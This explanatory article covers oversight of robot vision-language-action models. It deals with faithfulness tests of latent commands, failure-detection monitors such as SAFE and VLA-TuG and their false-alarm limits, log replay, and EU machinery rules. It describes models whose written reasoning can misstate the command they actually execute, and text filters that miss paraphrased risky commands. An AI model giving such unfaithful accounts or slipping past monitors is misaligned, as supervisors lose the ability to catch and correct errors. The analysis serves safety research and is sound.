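where *o* represents the future images, *a* the actions, *c* the instruction and *q* the robot's state. The second factor leaves out *c*. This amounts to assuming that once the future images are known, the instruction adds nothing to the choice of action. If the assumption holds, an instruction to fetch the apple can move the arm only by way of a predicted video in which the arm goes to the apple. DreamZero is a single network that receives all the inputs, however, so the training objective does not by itself guarantee this.

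Ye and colleagues observe that the robot's actions closely match the generated video in tasks the model was not trained on. They also find that larger video models make better predictions and control the robot better. Both results fit the idea that the actions depend on the video, but neither comes from an experiment that changed the video and observed how the arm responded.

It is less clear whether anyone could watch the video while the robot works. DreamZero produces an action chunk about seven times a second, and after each chunk it replaces the predicted images with real ones from the cameras. Controlling the arm doesn't require decoding the predictions into pictures. One of the methods that made DreamZero fast enough also removes noise from the video and the actions on separate schedules, so if the actions are ready first, the pictures could still be blurred.

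NVIDIA has since developed the idea into a product. GamesBeat's *Nvidia and robotics leaders take physical AI to the real world* reports that the company previewed GR00T N2 as a model based on DreamZero. In November 2026 NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2, which *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes as a world action model built on Cosmos, NVIDIA's family of world models. GR00T 2 is probably N2 under another name. According to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026), NVIDIA promised to publish the weights in December 2026.

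According to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), GR00T 2 uses one diffusion transformer for both images and actions. Unlike GR00T N1, it therefore has no separate System 1 that depends on embeddings from a VLM. A smaller version, Turbo, takes 124 milliseconds per prediction on a humanoid's onboard computer.

With five demonstrations per task, GR00T 2 succeeded in 95% of trials across 50 tasks. But Infobae notes that NVIDIA chose those tasks from ones where the model had already exceeded 80% success after five demonstrations, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it would do on an arbitrary new task.

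NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* describes a robot policy built on Cosmos 3 that can optionally output a video of what the cameras will see if the robot carries out its actions. GR00T 2 may offer this too, since it also builds on Cosmos.

For complex tasks, a separate reasoning model can direct GR00T 2 with marks that people can read, drawn on the camera image to show where to grip an object and where to put it. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026) reports that these marks raised success on short pick-and-place tasks from 40% to 92% on one robot and from 30% to 70% on another. The gain is good evidence that GR00T 2 uses the marks, which a matching video can't show.

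*Action Images* (2026) represents the robot's actions as images from several viewpoints. These images encode all seven numbers of the arm's command, so the model needs no separate part for actions. A person viewing them would see the command itself rather than a prediction made alongside it.

Video is also incomplete, since it can show the hand closing around a glass but not how hard the fingers press. GR00T 2 does not yet process touch directly, and Infobae reports that it sometimes misses small errors, such as a screw left half turned. A predicted video of the finished assembly could look convincing even with the screw half turned.

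### Changing the latent to test the description

A description is faithful to the command if it changes when the command changes, and in the same way. A researcher can test this by replacing the apple's latent with the tomato's, as in the test proposed for Helix, and comparing the new description with the object the robot takes.

| Object in the description | Object the robot takes | Likely explanation |
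|---|---|---|
| Tomato | Tomato | The description and the arm both depend on the swapped latent |
| Apple | Tomato | The description depends on something else, such as the instruction |
| Tomato | Apple | The latent identifies the target, but the controller relies on something else |
| Apple | Apple | The swap missed whatever identifies the target |

The swap is essential because the description and the arm both follow the instruction in ordinary runs, so they may agree nearly every time. The new latent should also come from a real run. A researcher who instead searched for an edit that made the describer write "tomato" would change the text but might not change anything the controller uses. Random edits of the same size would show how often the description and the arm change merely because the input is unfamiliar.

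Fast-ThinkAct would fail one version of this test because of its architecture. If the researcher swapped only the keys and values of the spatial tokens, the arm might go to the tomato, but the text could not change, because the verbalizer reads only the latents that come before those tokens. Swapping the six reasoning latents would be more informative, since they can affect both the text and the spatial tokens.

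For DreamZero, she could hold the predicted video fixed and change the instruction. If the arm then took a different object, the instruction would be affecting the actions through a route the video does not show.

LCB writes a sentence and then outputs the ACT token, whose embedding goes to the controller. A researcher can edit the sentence before the model outputs ACT, replacing "apple" with "tomato". If the arm then switches to the tomato, the sentence helps determine the command. If she instead swaps the embedding after the model has finished writing, the arm may switch while the sentence stays the same, so a person who reads only the sentence cannot detect the change. In Leap-VLA, editing the written reasoning could not affect the arm, because the action model's input does not depend on that reasoning.

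The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei* raises the same doubt about one of NVIDIA's driving models, whose written reasoning may not reliably reflect what happens inside the network.

A VLM can write a sentence that describes the scene correctly but misdescribes the command in its latent. Suppose the wine bottle stands on the right in every demonstration. The text loss trains the VLM to write that it will pick up the bottle, and the action loss trains it to produce a latent that sends the hand to the right. Both losses are low and the sentence always matches the movement in these demonstrations, even if the latent encodes the direction and not the bottle.

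Now someone moves the bottle to the left and puts a carton of orange juice in its old place. The VLM might output, "The wine bottle is on the left, next to the plate. I will pick it up." This description of the table is correct, so checking it against the camera image would reveal no error. But if the latent still encodes the bottle's old location, the hand goes to the carton. π0's arm made the same mistake in Li's test, though π0 outputs no text.

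## What people can check when the command is unreadable

Someone tells a kitchen robot to fetch a cup, and its hand moves towards a knife. If the robot's VLM sends written commands to the controller, as in Hi Robot, a supervisor can read the command to find the mistake. The VLM chose the wrong object if the command was "pick up the knife", and the controller went to the wrong place if it was "pick up the cup". In a system like Helix, the log holds a vector of numbers instead, and the supervisor can't tell from it which network made the mistake.

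A readable command helps with four jobs. With a latent, people have to do each of them another way.

| Job | With a written command | With a latent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the hand moves | Read the command, or have software block certain words | Limit force, speed and reach at the controller |
| Correction during the movement | Replace the command | Watch the arm, stop it, give System 2 a new instruction |
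| Diagnosis afterwards | Compare the logged command with the movement | Replay the logged latents |
| Proof for certification | Test the planner and the controller separately | Test the behaviour of the whole robot |

### Before the hand moves

Hi Robot's VLM writes a new command about once a second, which is too often for a person to approve each one. Software could pause the robot only when a command contains a risky word such as "knife". This filter would need little computing power and be easy to understand, but it would miss commands such as "pick up the sharp one".

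A latent vector contains no words, so a text filter can't screen it. An engineer could train a probe to recognise vectors for actions that target knives, but she would need a new probe after every joint retraining of the reasoning model and the controller.

Software can limit a robot's movement without interpreting the latent. In Helix 02, it could check the joint targets sent to System 0 and reject any that would move the robot too fast or outside a permitted area, though Figure does not describe such a filter. These limits reduce the harm from a mistake, but they don't detect the mistake. A robot moving slowly can still pick up a knife, and a force that is harmless from a padded finger can cut when applied through a blade.

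### While the hand is moving

A supervisor watching the arm may not see until late that it is reaching for the wrong object. Suppose a cup and a knife are 10 centimetres apart and the hand starts 50 centimetres from both. Halfway there, the straight paths to the two objects are only about 5 centimetres apart. At 0.5 metres per second, the supervisor then has half a second to notice the mistake and press the stop button. At 0.1 metres per second, she has two and a half seconds, so a speed limit is useful even though it can't prevent the mistake.

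The operator can also say "the cup, not the knife", since System 2 still takes commands in words. This works if System 2 misrecognized the first command or failed to use it. If it misidentifies the knife as a cup, repeating "cup" may produce much the same vector. If System 2 sent the controller a written command instead of a vector, she could see the error and rewrite the command herself. The nearest equivalent for a latent vector is steering, which needs a tested direction for the property she wants to change.

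### Alarms from the model's own features

Software can watch the model's activations as well as the arm. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small detector that takes a VLA's last-layer features at every step and outputs one score for how likely the run is to fail. In the simpler of its two versions, the score is a running sum,

*s*ₜ = σ(*g*(*e*₁)) + … + σ(*g*(*e*ₜ)),

where *e* is the feature vector at each step, *g* is a two-layer network, and σ turns its output into a number between 0 and 1. Steps that look like part of a success add almost nothing, and steps that look like part of a failure add nearly 1. In training, the detector needs to know only whether each run succeeded.

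The alarm goes off when the score crosses a threshold that varies over the run. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from successful runs, so that at most a chosen share of new successful runs should trigger a false alarm. This guarantee assumes that the new runs resemble the old ones. On unseen tasks, false alarms exceeded the chosen share in three of five test settings.

The simulated tests used 500 LIBERO runs each for OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, and another 800 runs in SimplerEnv for a reproduction of π0. The real test used 30 successful and 30 failed runs on each of 13 tasks, all from an arm controlled by π0-FAST. Failed LIBERO runs always last until the time limit, so a detector could separate failures from successes perfectly by timing the runs. *SAFE* prevents this by comparing all runs of a task at the same length.

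The results below give the probability, in percent, that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one. Guessing would give 50.

| Test of SAFE | Tasks used in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, average | 81 | 78 |
| Real arm | 87 | 64 |

The drop on the real arm matters most, because a household robot will often face tasks its detector was not trained on. *SAFE* suggests the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

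The detector adds less than a millisecond per step. In simulation, it often raised the alarm before a human annotator would have taken over. For π0-FAST on LIBERO, it caught 40% of the failures after only one step. The arm has barely moved by then, so these alarms probably reflect a difficult starting scene rather than a mistake in progress. In the two real-arm failures that *SAFE* illustrates, the alarm came only after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

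### Warning before the mistake

In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) blame badly timed alarms on SAFE's labels, which count every moment of a failed run as failure, including the normal start. Their detector first learns from signs in the actions, such as a frozen arm or action chunks that conflict. People then mark the moment of failure, but only in the runs where the detector is least certain.

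Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, make nearly the opposite choice. Their detector, VLA-TuG, treats every moment before the mistake as a sign of failure and leaves out everything after it. They argue that training on later moments teaches a detector to recognize runs that have already failed rather than runs that are about to fail. FailureSpot has to find the moment when the robot went wrong, whereas VLA-TuG has to give a warning before that moment.

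VLA-TuG, by Podolinsky and colleagues, also uses features closer to the conditioning latent than SAFE does. SAFE takes π0's features from the end of the action model, after that model has used the VLM's latent. VLA-TuG takes GR00T N1.7's features from layer 16 of the VLM, which supplies the action model's embeddings. It averages the embeddings for each camera and for the instruction, then passes the three averages to a small recurrent network.

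The table compares VLA-TuG with SAFE's recurrent version on GR00T N1.7. Each score is the share of failures that the detector caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score about 20%.

| Unseen tasks | SAFE | VLA-TuG |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, new task | 40.4 | 40.2 |
| Simulation, new combination of familiar elements | 41.2 | 47.0 |
| Simulation, new skill | 30.1 | 39.0 |
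| Real arm, new task | 25.1 | 25.8 |

VLA-TuG has a clear advantage when the robot needs a new skill. On the real arm, both detectors are only slightly better than random alarms, but the scores are noisy because each test had so few successful runs for setting the threshold.

### What an alarm is worth

Podolinsky and colleagues also calculate how often an alarm means a real failure. If a share *π* of runs fail, the detector catches at least a share *β* of the failures in time, and at most a share *α* of successful runs set it off, then

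P(failure | alarm) ≥ *πβ* / (*πβ* + (1 − *π*)*α*).

In the simulated tests, this lower bound was between 58% and 71%. But GR00T N1.7 failed in 58% of those runs, so a bound of 58% is no better than assuming that every run has the average chance of failing.

The bound also falls quickly as the robot becomes more reliable. With *β* at 35% and *α* at 20%, it is 71% when the robot fails 58% of the time, but only 8% when it fails 5% of the time. At the 5% failure rate, as many as eleven of every twelve alarms could be false, and a supervisor would soon ignore them.

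As a safeguard, the calibration method sets no threshold if it can't meet the targets for both missed failures and false alarms. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 tests, depending on the targets. An engineer then knows before using the robot that the detector is not good enough.

### What an alarm leaves out

People can't tell from SAFE's single score what went wrong with the knife, because the score could be equally high if System 2 chose the wrong object, if System 1 didn't use the vector, or if the cup was about to slip.

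VLA-TuG also predicts the kind of failure from a list of ten, including "wrong object". On unseen real tasks, its first guess was right only 8% more often than a baseline that always names the most common kind. Podolinsky and colleagues merge rare kinds before scoring, which by their rule leaves five groups, so the improvement is from 20% to about 22%. Only about three of the 254 real failures involved a wrong object, and these were merged with other kinds, so the result doesn't show whether the detector would recognise a hand going for the knife. Even a correct answer of "wrong object" would not show which network chose the object.

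Other detectors use different signals and miss different failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no examples of failure, because it checks for features unlike those in the training data and for disagreement between overlapping action chunks. A smooth reach for a knife in a familiar kitchen might trigger neither check. *VLA-Scope* (2026) uses a simple linear formula, so an engineer can see how much of the score came from the robot's actions and how much from its internal features, but not why the robot made the mistake. *SAFECAST* (2026) keeps SAFE's method but trains and calibrates it differently, to cope better with conditions unlike those in training.

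A VLM that watches the camera images can explain a failure in words. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tests one that judges whether the robot is failing now and adds a short explanation. The explanation might be that the hand is reaching for the knife, which is what a supervisor needs to know to stop the arm. But the VLM bases its explanation on the images, so it can't show what the latent specified, and it can react only once the mistake is visible.

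An alarm can still be useful when it doesn't identify the cause of the problem. In one simulated demonstration by Podolinsky and colleagues, VLA-TuG raised the alarm as the robot was about to drop a bowl into the wrong compartment of a drainer. The software paused the VLA, nudged the gripper towards the correct compartment and let the VLA continue. The robot then completed the task. Podolinsky and colleagues chose the nudges by hand and give no success rate for them.

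### Replaying the log

To find the cause of a failure, an engineer can run the controller again on the recorded data. For a robot like Helix, the log would have to include the vectors, System 1's camera images, the robot's state and the exact time of each, because the two systems don't wait for each other. For GR00T, it would also have to include the random noise that each action chunk started from.

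Storage is not a serious obstacle to saving the latents. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 8 kilobytes, so saving eight a second would take about 236 megabytes an hour. GR00T N1's larger message, sent once per 0.8-second chunk, would take about 1.5 gigabytes an hour. An engineer could also save only System 2's inputs and recompute the latents later, if she kept the same weights.

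She would first check whether the replay reproduces the reach for the knife. If it doesn't, the timing or the motors may be at fault. Next, as in the faithfulness test, she would replace the vector with one from a run in which the robot fetched the cup from a similar table. If the predicted movement turns towards the cup, the original vector was probably at fault, but if it still goes to the knife, the problem is probably in System 1.

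The replay covers only the start of the corrected movement, because once the predicted hand leaves its recorded path, the recorded images no longer show what the cameras would have seen. The replacement vector may also encode where the cup stood in the other run. Comparing a written command with a video takes a minute, while this procedure needs a specialist and access to the model.

### When the words are right and the hand is wrong

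Written commands have a weakness too, because the controller may not follow them. In the simulated LIBERO-X tests by Podolinsky and colleagues, GR00T N1.7 was always given an instruction that named the correct object. Yet 37% of its 1,258 failures were "wrong object" failures. These made up about 465 of 2,180 runs, or more than a fifth.

A supervisor who approved those instructions would have approved all these mistakes. On the real arm, such mistakes made up only 1.2% of failures, perhaps because that model had trained on demonstrations of the same eight tasks. Both figures depend on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which classified the failures from video.

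A written command lets people check what the planner chose, but not whether the controller follows it. They need speed limits and a stop button whether the command is text or a latent vector. A written command does make mistakes much easier to diagnose, because it shows whether the planner or the controller made them.

### Proof for certification

An inspector who can't read the latent has to judge the robot by what it does. If it makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, she can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the robot takes a knife in fewer than one in 1,000 requests, she would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake, and the result would apply only to kitchens like those tested.

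When a planner gives written commands, engineers can test it on thousands of photographs without moving a robot arm, although the controller still needs physical trials. If engineers retrain both parts of a latent-based robot together, they have to repeat the physical trials for the whole system.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Annex III, published on EUR-Lex, contains several duties for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy:

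- The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must make it possible to keep these data for a year.
- Where relevant, the machine must tell operators about its planned actions, such as "what it is going to do and why".

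None of these duties requires a readable latent. The records concern safety systems, such as software that stops the arm near a person, and might not include what System 2 sent to System 1. The duty to communicate comes closest, but a describer could produce a clear sentence that misstates the command. The annex also requires a five-year log of safety software versions. If the log covers the robot's networks, it would help an engineer find the right weights for a replay.

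The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* will also require third-party assessment of self-evolving components that use machine learning for safety functions. A controller whose weights stay fixed after training may not count as self-evolving.

The EU's AI Act has separate requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. A regulation in force since 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changes how those requirements apply to machinery. The European Commission must write the relevant ones into the Machinery Regulation through further legal acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that the requirements' practical effect will depend on what those acts contain.
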